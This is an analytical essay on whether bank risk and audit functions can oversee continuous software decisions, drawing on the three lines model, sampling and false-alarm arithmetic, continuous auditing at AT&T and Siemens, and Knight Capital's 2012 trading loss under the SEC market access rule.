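# Whether an independent risk function can oversee decisions that software makes continuously

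## What a second-line risk function does, and why continuous decisions are hard for it

Banks and many other large organisations divide the control of risk among three groups. The staff who run the business own the risks they take. A separate risk and compliance function sets limits on those risks and challenges the decisions behind them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board of directors. This arrangement is usually called the three lines model, or in older documents the "three lines of defence". In the autumn 2025 survey behind the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, 72% of 3,235 internal auditors and risk professionals said their organisation used the model, though people who answer such a survey probably work in places keener on it than most.

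The second-line model developed around decisions that people made one at a time and that others could review before they took effect. Software now makes a large share of a bank's decisions, from blocking a card to placing an order on an exchange. More recently, banks have begun to use AI agents, which plan and take a series of actions with little or no approval of each step. Whether a risk function independent of the business can still oversee such decisions depends on what work it does and how long that work takes.

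### Who sits in each line, and who answers to whom

A bank's first line consists of its lenders, traders and branch staff, their managers, and whoever runs the software they use. *The Three Lines Model*, published by the international Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), also places support departments such as human resources and IT in the first line. All of these people report to the chief executive through the heads of their businesses.

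Risk management and compliance make up the second line, usually under a chief risk officer and a chief compliance officer. Their powers can be considerable. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, has guidelines that require large banks to have a written risk governance framework. Independent risk management designs the framework, which includes limits for the bank's material activities, and the board or its risk committee approves it.

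Second-line staff do not report to the people whose decisions they challenge, but they are usually still part of management. The Internal Audit Foundation asked 1,814 respondents from organisations with a separate risk management function whom that function mainly reported to. The most common answers were the chief risk officer (35%) and the chief executive (20%). Only 5% named the board, and another 5% its audit committee. The IIA considers a chief risk officer part of management even when the officer reports directly to the board, which gives "a degree of independence". It also says that when second-line staff set policy or decide limits, somebody else has to check the result.

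That somebody is internal audit, the third line, which answers to the board, normally through the audit committee. In practice, internal audit is less separate from management and the second line than the diagrams show. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) notes that auditors commonly report to the committee on the substance of their work and to a senior manager on administrative matters. Nearly a third of respondents to the Internal Audit Foundation's survey said that their head of audit also had some second-line duties. A head of audit with such duties might end up auditing their own work.

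*Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a 2015 paper by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues at the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, gives the standard reason for having an independent risk function. People who take risks often gain more from success than they lose from failure, they think in the short term, and they tend to be optimists. A bank therefore needs the decision to be reviewed by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on its going ahead. The IIA's 2026 draft, as the Society for Corporate Governance summarises it, lists the conditions for real independence, none of which concerns speed: suitable reporting relationships, authority over one's own scope and plans, unrestricted access to information, and protection from retaliation.

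Suppose a manufacturer asks a bank for a £200 million loan. A relationship manager in the first line writes the case for lending. A credit officer in the risk function reads it, compares the amount with the bank's limits for that borrower and that industry, and questions the sales forecast. The officer may ask for more collateral or a smaller loan, or may refuse. Bank supervisors call such a review "effective challenge" when the reviewer has the competence, independence and standing to force changes. Some months later, an internal auditor uses the file to check whether the officer challenged the proposal or just signed it.

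The whole process might take three weeks, during which the money stays where it is. This delay is the main reason the review works. It also helps that the file contains the reasons for the loan, that its author sits a few floors away and can answer questions, and that the bank makes so few loans of this size that an officer can easily spend several days on each. Banks built their risk functions around cases like this. According to *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, risk management before 1990 consisted mainly of a credit department, the matching of assets with liabilities, and controls on spending.

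### How the model spread

The three lines model seems to have no single inventor. The UK's Financial Services Authority remarked in 2003 that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history by Protecht, which sells risk software. European associations of risk managers and internal auditors drew the now familiar diagram in 2010, in guidance on an EU company law directive, after the 2008 financial crisis had given banks and their regulators a strong reason to want one. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) adapted the diagram for a position paper in January 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, included the three lines in its governance principles in 2015.

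The 2013 paper may not have been meant as a blueprint for running a bank. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the risk writer Norman Marks recalls asking IIA leaders at the time what the model was for. He says they told him that it explained internal audit and its relations with everyone else, and that they did not intend organisations to adopt it as a governance framework. Many organisations nevertheless adopted it as one.

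The IIA revised the model in July 2020, after more than 2,000 practitioners had commented. It dropped the word "defense" because organisations also have to take risks to succeed, and because auditors advise as well as guard. Critics had complained that "lines" suggested silos, and a sequence in which the second line waits for the first to finish. The IIA now describes roles that operate at the same time and that an organisation may separate or blend. This flexibility suits a small company, but it also lets the team that runs a piece of software supply most of the challenge to it, which is harder to reconcile with the case for independence.

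A new statement replaced the IIA's earlier position paper on 8 July 2026 but kept the three roles as they were in 2020. It now describes the second line as providing "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Marks objects that this description is too broad, since production supervisors and financial analysts could arguably meet it.

### The 2013 criticism and the reply

After the LIBOR rate-rigging scandal, a committee of both Houses of the UK Parliament, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, examined standards in the industry. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that the three lines model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. Risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, and much of the system had become a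 matter of following processes without exercising judgement. Some of the executives who best understood the growing risks could not reach the board.

The Commission asked for the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and stronger protection of their independence. It did not propose to abolish the second line. It also wanted a named senior person to hold each key responsibility because, in words the Bank of England quoted in its response, "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". A regime of this kind took effect for UK banks in March 2016.

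Daisley and colleagues replied that the principles were sound but that banks had adopted them half-heartedly. The consultants' clients had little faith in the model, so they never translated it into job descriptions or process design, and then found that it did not work. The consultants list symptoms including teams that claim to cover all three lines at once, and risk functions so absorbed in regulatory projects that nobody has examined the loan portfolio for some time. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the British professional body, had similarly interpreted the Commission's report in 2013 as a criticism of banks for blurring the lines.

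Both replies come from interested parties, since Oliver Wyman sells advice on risk management and the auditors are themselves the third line. The argument from poor implementation is also hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. If large, well-advised banks repeatedly fail to implement a framework, the framework itself has a fault, even if only vagueness. *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, a study in the Journal of Operational Risk, found no common understanding of the model among the firms it covered, and several layers of control inside the first line alone. *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander all revised their versions, and that bankers complained that risk controllers inside the business had proved costly.

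Later cases support the Commission's view on status. The Chartered IIA examined firms that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had fined and found that in many of them, audit and compliance teams had identified and reported the weaknesses well in advance, sometimes by years. Corrective action then stalled, and these second- and third-line teams could not make anyone act.

This dispute, however, is about whether people with the right standing ask hard questions and get a response, and both sides assume there is time to ask. Daisley and colleagues say that challenge matters most in strategy, product pricing, capital management, and mergers and acquisitions. Decisions in these areas can all wait for a meeting. Better access to the board would have helped a compliance officer whose warnings went unheeded for two years, but it doesn't help one who learns of a decision after the software has made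 several thousand more.

### Continuous decisions and the five ways to oversee them

Continuous decisions are those that software makes in a steady stream, too fast or in too great a number for a person to review each one before it takes effect. In an imaginary example, a bank runs an AI agent that refunds fees, changes customers' details and releases payments that another system has held. The agent takes 50,000 actions a day, or one every 1.7 seconds around the clock. Each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, such as releasing a payment to a fraudster, so the agent takes five harmful actions on an average day. An overseer has five options.

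**Approve each action.** In this human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. It is the nearest equivalent of the credit officer. If a reviewer needs two minutes per action, 50,000 actions take 1,667 hours. At seven hours of reviewing a day, the bank needs about 240 people, and the agent can go no faster than they do. Each reviewer would meet a harmful action roughly once in ten working weeks, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If the reviewers belong to the risk function, it also loses independence because it becomes a stage in the production process, and another group must challenge its approvals. Approval remains practical for a small subset of actions, such as payments above £100,000, where the decision is in effect a discrete one again.

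A hard limit is a cap set in advance and enforced by a separate system, which blocks any action that would exceed it. The second line might cap each refund at £200 and the day's total at £50,000. Agreeing on the figures and testing the system could take a few people several weeks. After that, each check adds a few thousandths of a second and almost no labour, apart from handling legitimate actions that the cap has blocked. No other method prevents harm with so little ongoing delay and labour. But someone must have foreseen the harm and expressed it as a rule, so these caps would not stop a £150 refund to a thief. Limits also become outdated, because the OCC guidelines require independent risk management to review the framework only once a year at minimum, while a software team may change an agent every week.

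In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person watches the system live and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Filling one seat day and night takes at least five people on 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The agent acts every 1.7 seconds, too fast for anyone to read each action, so the watcher relies on totals and alerts from a monitoring program, and on whoever chose what the screen displays. The watcher's practical ability to intervene also depends on speed. If they take five minutes to notice a fault, understand it and act, the agent will complete about 170 more actions in the meantime, whatever their formal authority.

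**Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards** is the auditor's traditional method. It takes the least staff time of the methods that involve human judgement about individual actions. One person can read 200 actions in a day at two minutes each. The review doesn't prevent any mistakes that day, but it can reveal a pattern of mistakes that the bank then corrects. It is much less likely to do so when the mistakes are rare.

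**Stop the system.** A stop control, which trading rules call "kill functionality", halts the software at once. It is inexpensive to build and needs no reserve staff beyond someone on call with the authority to use it. But using it stops the other 49,995 actions along with the five harmful ones, so either customers wait or the bank finds people to do the work. It also can't recover payments already sent. The person on call has to decide within minutes, on partial information, and will know to act only if a limit, a watcher or a reviewer has revealed a problem.

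The independent function therefore has most of its influence over such an agent before the agent starts, when people choose the limits, the alerts and the conditions for stopping it. FMSB recommends involving all three lines early rather than leaving challenge to a late stage; its reasons are unrelated to software, but when decisions are continuous there may be no late stage at which to object.

### What a daily sample can find

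Sampling deserves a closer look because it is the habit that risk and audit staff are most likely to carry over from loan files. Let *p* be the chance that any one action is harmful and *n* the number of actions in a random sample. A single sampled action is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* of them are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the harmful actions occur independently of one another. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action is therefore

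1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 200, the result is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Larger samples do better, at a price:

| Actions reviewed per day | Chance of including a harmful one | Reviewers needed, at two minutes an action |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 48 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 143 |

The exact sample size for a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), or 29,956 actions, which is 60% of the day's work. If the reviewers knew that exactly five of the day's actions were harmful, they would need about 22,500, which is still 45% of the day's work. These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every harmful action in the sample. A reviewer who misses half of them would need a sample of about 60,000, more than the 50,000 actions the agent takes in a day.

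A single reviewer who reads 200 actions every day needs 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, and by then the agent has taken around 750 harmful actions. If all 200 actions in a day's sample are harmless, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about 1.5%. A rate just under that would still mean more than 700 harmful actions a day.

Sampling is still useful for faults that are common and individually minor, such as a missing signature or a clumsy letter. If the agent gets one action in 100 wrong, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of containing an error, and a few days of reading will give a fair estimate of the error rate. Sampling is poor at finding the rare, serious faults that a risk function most wants to catch.

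A reviewer can improve the odds of finding a harmful action by choosing where to look. Suppose that 90% of the harmful actions fall among 1,000 payments to newly added accounts. A sample of 200 drawn only from those payments has roughly a 59% chance of including one, for the same day's work. But someone has to know in advance that harmful actions are concentrated in payments to new accounts, and the sample gives no information about the other 49,000 actions.

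The other option is to have a program examine every action instead of a sample. FMSB suggests this for internal audit, arguing that computing power now allows the analysis of all activity. A program that reads all 50,000 actions has no sampling gap, but it has to pick out five harmful actions from 49,995 harmless ones. Unless it very rarely flags a harmless action, its false alarms will far outnumber the real cases.

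## Continuous auditing at AT&amp;T and the automatic checking of company controls

The idea of having a program check all of a system's work is much older than AI agents. In the late 1980s, the internal auditors of AT&T, the American telephone company, had to audit billing systems that ran on mainframes in several data centres and left few paper records. Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, built them a tool called the Continuous Process Audit System. Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018) introduced it as an early example of continuous auditing, in which auditors use software to test transactions or controls every day or so instead of testing a sample once a year.

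### What the AT&T system measured

The designers did not want to slow down billing, so they left its software almost untouched. According to Vasarhelyi's *CPAS/CCM experiences* (1996), the mainframes already produced regular reports for managers. The team added an instruction that sent copies of certain reports to a separate workstation belonging to the auditors. About every ten minutes, a small program collected the new arrivals, picked out the figures the auditors wanted and stored them in a database.

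The simplest figures were counts and totals, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number the system had held back because of serious data errors, and the dollars it had billed. The workstation compared each figure with a standard and displayed an alarm if the figure exceeded it. Other tests compared the figures with one another. Dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed error checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held over. If $10 million of invoices arrive, $200,000 fail, and the value held over grows by $300,000, the company should bill $9.5 million. If it bills $9.1 million, $400,000 is unaccounted for, even though the total might look normal by itself.

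Vasarhelyi extends this reasoning to a whole chain of steps, using an invented system for billing long-distance calls. Other telephone companies send in call records on magnetic tape. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, a call costs $0.71, and a 25% discount applies to 47% of the total. Each tape should therefore lead to bills of about

(130,000 ÷ 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

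An auditor who knows only how many tapes arrived can thus estimate what the company should bill for them. A large shortfall suggests that records have gone missing. The more the ratios vary, the larger the shortfall must be to stand out. If the number of tapes per dataset normally varies between 1.8 and 2.8, then anything from $29,100 to $45,300 per tape is normal, and a fault that loses a tenth of the calls will often raise no alarm.

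Vasarhelyi concluded from experience with the system that it needed several levels of alarm. Minor alarms would report faults in the auditing system itself. Low-level operational alarms would go to the managers who ran the billing. More serious ones would go to the auditor and trigger an "exception audit", an investigation of that problem. The most serious would also go to top management.

In the AT&T system, "continuously" meant daily. A day's delay matters little for a telephone bill, which the company can correct the following month, but it would be too long for the AI agent in the earlier example, which releases payments. The system also worked mainly from totals, which a single fraudulent bill among millions would hardly change.

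Setting the standards was harder than collecting the data. Vasarhelyi thought that most organisations probably lacked the records and experience to say what a normal day looked like. He also admitted that there was "very little validation" of the rules the team built into the system, so an auditor who trusted the absence of alerts was relying on largely untested rules.

### From checking totals to checking controls at Siemens

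Continuous control monitoring applies the same approach to a company's controls. The software checks whether people have only the permissions they should, whether required approvals exist, and how often staff override controls. One reason to do this, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Continuous Auditing* (2015), is that IT controls often deteriorate before errors show up in the data.

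The German engineering company Siemens tried the method in the mid-2000s. It ran much of its business on SAP, software that handles purchasing, payments and accounts in one system. In *Continuous IT System Auditing*, a master's thesis based on published accounts of the project, Walker (2015) reports that one audit took almost 70 person-days and that the auditors could reach each site only once every two years. That was too slow for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that made companies and their outside auditors vouch for internal controls over financial reporting.

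Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006) describe the pilot in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*. They built a separate system that could read Siemens's data but not change it, as at AT&T. They then had to divide the auditors' existing programme of checks into parts they could write as exact rules and parts that still needed a person.

By Walker's account, Siemens at first expected to automate 25% of its audit actions, but the figure rose to 68% once the work began, mainly because the auditors redesigned their checks to suit a computer. About half of the controls needed little or no change, and another quarter became usable after redesign. Many checks moved from a two-year cycle to a daily one. These second-hand figures come from one company and treat all checks as equally important, so the remaining third could easily include the checks that matter most.

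It is hard to tell how far other companies followed. A PricewaterhouseCoopers survey from June 2006, cited in *Continuous auditing* (Alles, Tostes and colleagues, 2006), found that half of US companies used continuous auditing techniques and that 31% of the rest planned to. Yet a survey of Europe, the Middle East and Africa from about 2013, reported in Compact's *Continuous auditing continuous monitoring (CA/CM)*, found that adoption was still low. Organisations liked the idea, but many did not know how to apply it or make the business case. The two surveys covered different regions, and the American one may have counted any company with a few recurring queries. Both are too old to show how common the practice is in 2026.

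### Turning a written rule into a test

Many companies have a rule that no one may both create and pay a supplier. It is meant to stop an employee from inventing a supplier and sending it the company's money. An auditor on a site visit might interview the purchasing manager and look through a few user accounts. To have a program do the checking, someone has to go through roughly these steps:

1. Translate the verbs into permissions. "Create" becomes every permission that lets a user add a supplier record, and "pay" becomes every permission that lets a user release a payment. A large system may have several of each, and leaving one out creates a gap.
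2. Find the data. The program needs a list of users, the roles each user holds and the permissions that come with each role.
3. State the rule exactly. For each user, the program combines the permissions from all of that user's roles. It raises an alert if the combined list contains at least one "create" permission and at least one "pay" permission.
4. Test what people did as well as what they could do. The program matches the log of new suppliers against the log of payments, and raises an alert if the same user created a supplier and paid it.
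5. Record the exceptions. An office with three staff may be unable to separate the two duties, so the program needs to know who approved the exception and when it expires.
6. Decide how often to run the test and who receives the alerts. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests, for example, checking for duplicate invoices daily but purchase cards monthly, when the card company's data arrives.
7. Set up a dummy account that breaks the rule, and see whether an alert reaches the right person.

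The finished test can check every user every night, which no visiting auditor could do. But it is narrower than the rule, because it misses an employee who borrows a colleague's password, two employees who work together, and an employee who changes the bank details of an existing supplier instead of creating a new one.

It also covers only what the software records. *Design and Implementation of Continuous Monitoring and Auditing in SAP Enterprise Resource* acknowledges that its monitoring system cannot investigate transactions outside SAP. Van Decker, a commentator quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008), explains that packages of this kind also typically lack checks on data passing between applications, because they do not control those transfers. Companies, including Siemens, bought additional audit software to fill the gap.

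Some controls cannot be turned into automatic checks. Vasarhelyi gives the example of a clerk who processes sales invoices under a supervisor. A computer can take over the numbering and arithmetic, but the supervision disappears, along with what he calls the "sniff test", the ability to notice something odd that nobody defined in advance. A program can count the signatures on a batch of approvals, but the count doesn't show whether anybody read what they were signing. He also describes a manager with authority to spend $1,000 who splits a larger purchase into pieces below that limit, so that each piece passes the test. The company can add a test that totals the manager's purchases from each supplier over a month, but only after someone has thought of the trick.

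Vasarhelyi concluded that researchers had failed to find a good way to measure "soft controls" such as supervision. Effective challenge, the second line's most important work, is a soft control. An auditor can tell from a log that a credit officer sent a loan proposal back with three questions, but not whether they were the right questions. Programs can now read the text of a loan file, which they could not do in 1996, so they can probably check more of this work, but someone would still have to judge whether the program recognises a good question.

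### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that a monitor reads all 50,000 of the daily actions of the bank's AI agent, catches 90% of the five harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sounds like a good monitor. On an average day it raises

- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 genuine alerts, and
- 0.01 × 49,995 ≈ 500 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine because harmful actions are rare. 1% of a very large number of harmless actions is far more than 90% of five harmful ones. Even a much more accurate monitor produces many false alerts. The following figures assume that it still catches 90% of the harmful actions.

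| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 47% |

The monitor is still far better than a random sample. Reviewers who read 504 actions chosen at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful one, while those who read the monitor's 504 alerts will usually see four or five. But reviewing the alerts takes a lot of labour. An alert often takes longer to settle than a routine approval, because the reviewer has to find out what happened. At 20 minutes each, the day's alerts take 168 hours, or 24 people. Each reviewer would handle about 21 alerts a day and find a genuine case roughly once a week, and reviewers who find so few tend to start closing alerts quickly.

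Alles, Brennan and colleagues met this problem at Siemens, where they identified preventing "alarm floods" as one of the critical tasks. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns of large numbers of flagged transactions at first, and expects them to fall as staff refine the tests and improve the controls.

The simplest remedy is to raise the monitor's threshold. Suppose the bank does this, and false alerts fall from 500 to 50 a day while the share of harmful actions caught falls from 90% to 60%. The reviewers' workload drops by nearly 90%, but the monitor misses two harmful actions a day, or 730 a year, up from about 180. Anyone who learns the threshold can also stay below it, like the manager with the $1,000 limit.

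Ranking keeps all the alerts but orders them, perhaps by the amount of money involved, and the reviewers work down the list until the day ends. The bank has a record of the alerts at the bottom but does nothing about them. If it ranks by amount, alerts about a thief who takes £150 refunds may stay at the bottom indefinitely.

Grouping helps when many alerts have the same cause. One badly formatted address field might produce 300 alerts, and treating them as one case could save about 100 hours. But a reviewer will probably look at a handful and close the rest, including any that involve real theft. Grouping can also reveal harm that no single alert would show. Vasarhelyi noted that individual transactions can look acceptable while a pattern across them points to fraud or a recurring error.

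At Siemens, the researchers arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent them to different people according to their roles. This spreads the work and gets each alarm to someone who understands it. But the person who best understands an alarm is often the manager whose department caused it, who also has the most reason to explain it away. The AT&T scheme had the same weakness, since its low-level alarms went to operating management. An independent risk function needs at least to see which alarms managers closed and why.

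### Who should run the monitor

All these remedies require someone to decide which alerts the company will ignore. If the business decides, it chooses how closely others watch it. If audit or the second line decides, that function has partly designed the monitor, so someone else has to judge whether it works well.

In 1996 Vasarhelyi wanted auditors involved "from cradle-to-grave" in a company's controls, including the design of the controls, the standards and the monitoring. There are practical reasons for this. Auditors know what tends to go wrong, they have little stake in the results of the business, and if they do not build a monitor, perhaps nobody will. Alles, Tostes and colleagues saw no obstacle either, writing that internal audit, which typically does this work, "faces no independence issues with the firm".

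That may be true of the independence rules for outside auditors, who certify a company's accounts and must keep their distance from its management. But an audit department that sets alert thresholds still has to judge its own work. Suppose it sets a threshold at $10,000 and a clerk steals $9,900 a month for a year. The department must then report to the board that it chose the threshold badly.

The Institute of Internal Auditors took the opposite view in its 2015 guide, which says management "should own and perform continuous monitoring" and auditors should test whether it works. Auditors may develop a test and then hand it over to management, but owning the monitoring would presumably impair their objectivity. They can do less testing of their own where management monitors thoroughly, but should do more where it does not. Compact likewise treats monitoring as management's responsibility.

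The handover can work. According to the business magazine CFO, internal auditors at Talecris promoted a monitoring tool that business-unit staff then adopted as their own. Vasarhelyi, who watched the project, found their sense of ownership "impressive" but was unsure whether other companies would show the same. Walker distinguishes continuous auditing from continuous monitoring by who owns the process, but then treats the two as the same because the owners can share the results. Sharing results is not enough to make them the same, because the owner still sets the thresholds.

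By "management" the guide means the first and second lines together, so it rules out ownership by internal audit but doesn't choose between the other two. This gap matters more for a bank's risk function than for its auditors, because either choice has drawbacks. A second line that runs the monitor can set the thresholds without pressure from the business, but it must also deal with the alerts, which would take 24 people in the example above. Staff in the business may stop checking their own work because they expect the risk department's program to catch mistakes. If the monitor can also hold payments, the second line becomes a stage in production, just as it would by approving each action. If the first line runs the monitor, the second line may see only the alerts that the first line's settings produce.

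The most workable arrangement is probably for the first line to run the monitor and answer the alerts, while the second line approves the thresholds and any change to them and has its own access to the underlying data. The AT&T and Siemens systems both worked from copied or read-only data, so such access need not disturb the business. A risk function could use the same method to run a few tests of its own without taking over all the alerts. Internal audit would then check both lines.

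Whoever checks the monitor has to look for what it missed. The guide suggests that auditors review the anomalies the monitor detected, management's response to them, and the security and change control around the monitor. These checks are sensible, but auditors can't use them to estimate how many harmful transactions went through without an alert. Sampling the unflagged actions would not help much either, because the bank's monitor leaves only one harmful action among them every two days. A better test is to run 100 invented harmful actions through a copy of the monitor. If it flags 90 of them, its true catch rate for actions of that kind is probably between about 82% and 95%. The test doesn't measure the catch rate for kinds of harm that nobody thought to invent, which could be as low as zero.

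## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the US market access rule

Daily checks were fast enough for telephone bills and supplier records, but trading software can use up a firm's capital before anyone finishes reading an alert. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through its trading software on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and exchanges, investigated the loss. Most of what follows comes from its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

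### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight's order router was software that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them out. An order for 500 shares might become five child orders of 100 shares each. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new code for the router so that its customers could take part.

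The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function would have kept sending child orders indefinitely, but nobody noticed because it was not in use. In 2012 Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, which was a yes-or-no marker on each order.

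Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. An order with the flag set to "yes" would now trigger the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Knight's staff had a warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived.

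After the opening, the eighth server sent out child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but the router did not receive that information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight now held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back.

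The technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the old code was still on those servers, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg there too.

Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. The loss brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the company merged with a rival in July 2013.

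### Loss rate and stopping time

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of $10.2 million a minute. The true rate varied, since the attempted fix brought more servers into the fault and Knight only realised the loss as it got rid of the positions. The average is still useful, because it separates two things that a firm can control. If *r* is the rate of loss and *T* the time it takes to stop the software, then

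exposure = *r* × *T*.

At Knight's rate, a stop after five minutes would have cost about $51 million, after one minute $10 million, and after one second $170,000.

*T* includes the time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes finding out what it was and how to end it. Noticing can take much longer. In March 2026 the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $9 million, under a different rule, over a failure in 2023. According to RTTNews' *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Mln Over 2023 Trading Disruption*, the exchange did not know the full scope of the problem for nearly 90 minutes after trading began.

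A hard limit on the size of a position caps the exposure however fast the software runs. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight used partly for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so at a steady pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of those positions. At the same percentage, enforcing the $2 million limit would have kept the loss to about $140,000.

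But Knight had only recorded the $2 million limit and had not connected the account to any control that could block an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions after the trades had happened and sent no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. On busy mornings, the monitor ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Knight knew how to build better controls, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

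### What the market access rule required

A rule against this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when about $1 trillion of value briefly disappeared from US shares. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest from the end of November 2011.

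The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

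| The rule's requirement | Knight on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Block orders that would exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit connected to the sending of orders; limits for some trading groups ignored orders still outstanding |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Several checks before the router, but no adequate check on what left it |
| Review the controls at least yearly | Reviews that did not consider a fault in the router |
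| Chief executive certifies that the controls comply | A certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply |

Knight checked for erroneous orders too early. The customers' 212 orders were reasonable when they passed the checks, but the router then turned them into millions of unreasonable ones. The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If 500 shares go in and 600 come out, the control blocks the last 100. This doesn't require judging how much the firm can afford to lose, but the control has to come after the last program that can change an order.

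Limits can also fail if they ignore outstanding orders. Suppose a trading group has a limit of $100 million, holds $99 million of shares and has another $20 million of buy orders waiting at exchanges. The group would pass a check that counts only completed trades, yet it may end up with $119 million. Knight averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so many orders could be on their way to the market between one check and the next.

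The rule also puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", to stop a broker from leaving the limits to its customers or a supplier. It does not settle which of the broker's own departments should set them, so a broker could apparently comply with reasonable limits that its own traders chose. The preceding rule in the Code, for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives, does refer to monitoring risk "independent of the business or trading units". European trading rules go further and call for independent monitoring during trading.

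### Where Knight's compliance staff stood

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department led an assessment of these controls with the business and technology staff, and they concluded that Knight complied. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or note that the risk monitor could not stop an order.

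Even the list had large gaps. The compliance department's September 2011 draft left out a trading group responsible for a significant share of Knight's orders. Another desk was missing until July 2012, although it had sent erroneous trades in the preceding months. The supervisory control group that carried out the regular reviews had to spend much of its time correcting the description before it could evaluate anything in it.

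The reporting arrangements were also odd for a second-line function. Knight's written procedures required a senior member of the business unit under review to approve the control group's work, which a compliance analyst then looked at again twice a year. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to record that the controls existed.

Knight could also have learned from an incident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million at Monday's market open. Knight restricted the system's operating hours, changed one of its controls and added a line to a checklist. It did not consider whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

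The SEC says Knight relied mainly on its technology team to respond on the day of the accident. It doesn't say which departments the senior staff who saw the position came from, and it doesn't mention anyone from risk or compliance trying to halt the router. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The second line's opportunity to act therefore came in the year before the accident, most of which it spent on an inventory.

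### Are automatic limits the answer?

The usual lesson from Knight is that only automatic limits act fast enough. This is true for the first few seconds. The account passed its limit within seconds, and a person who took even one minute to respond would have allowed $10 million of losses.

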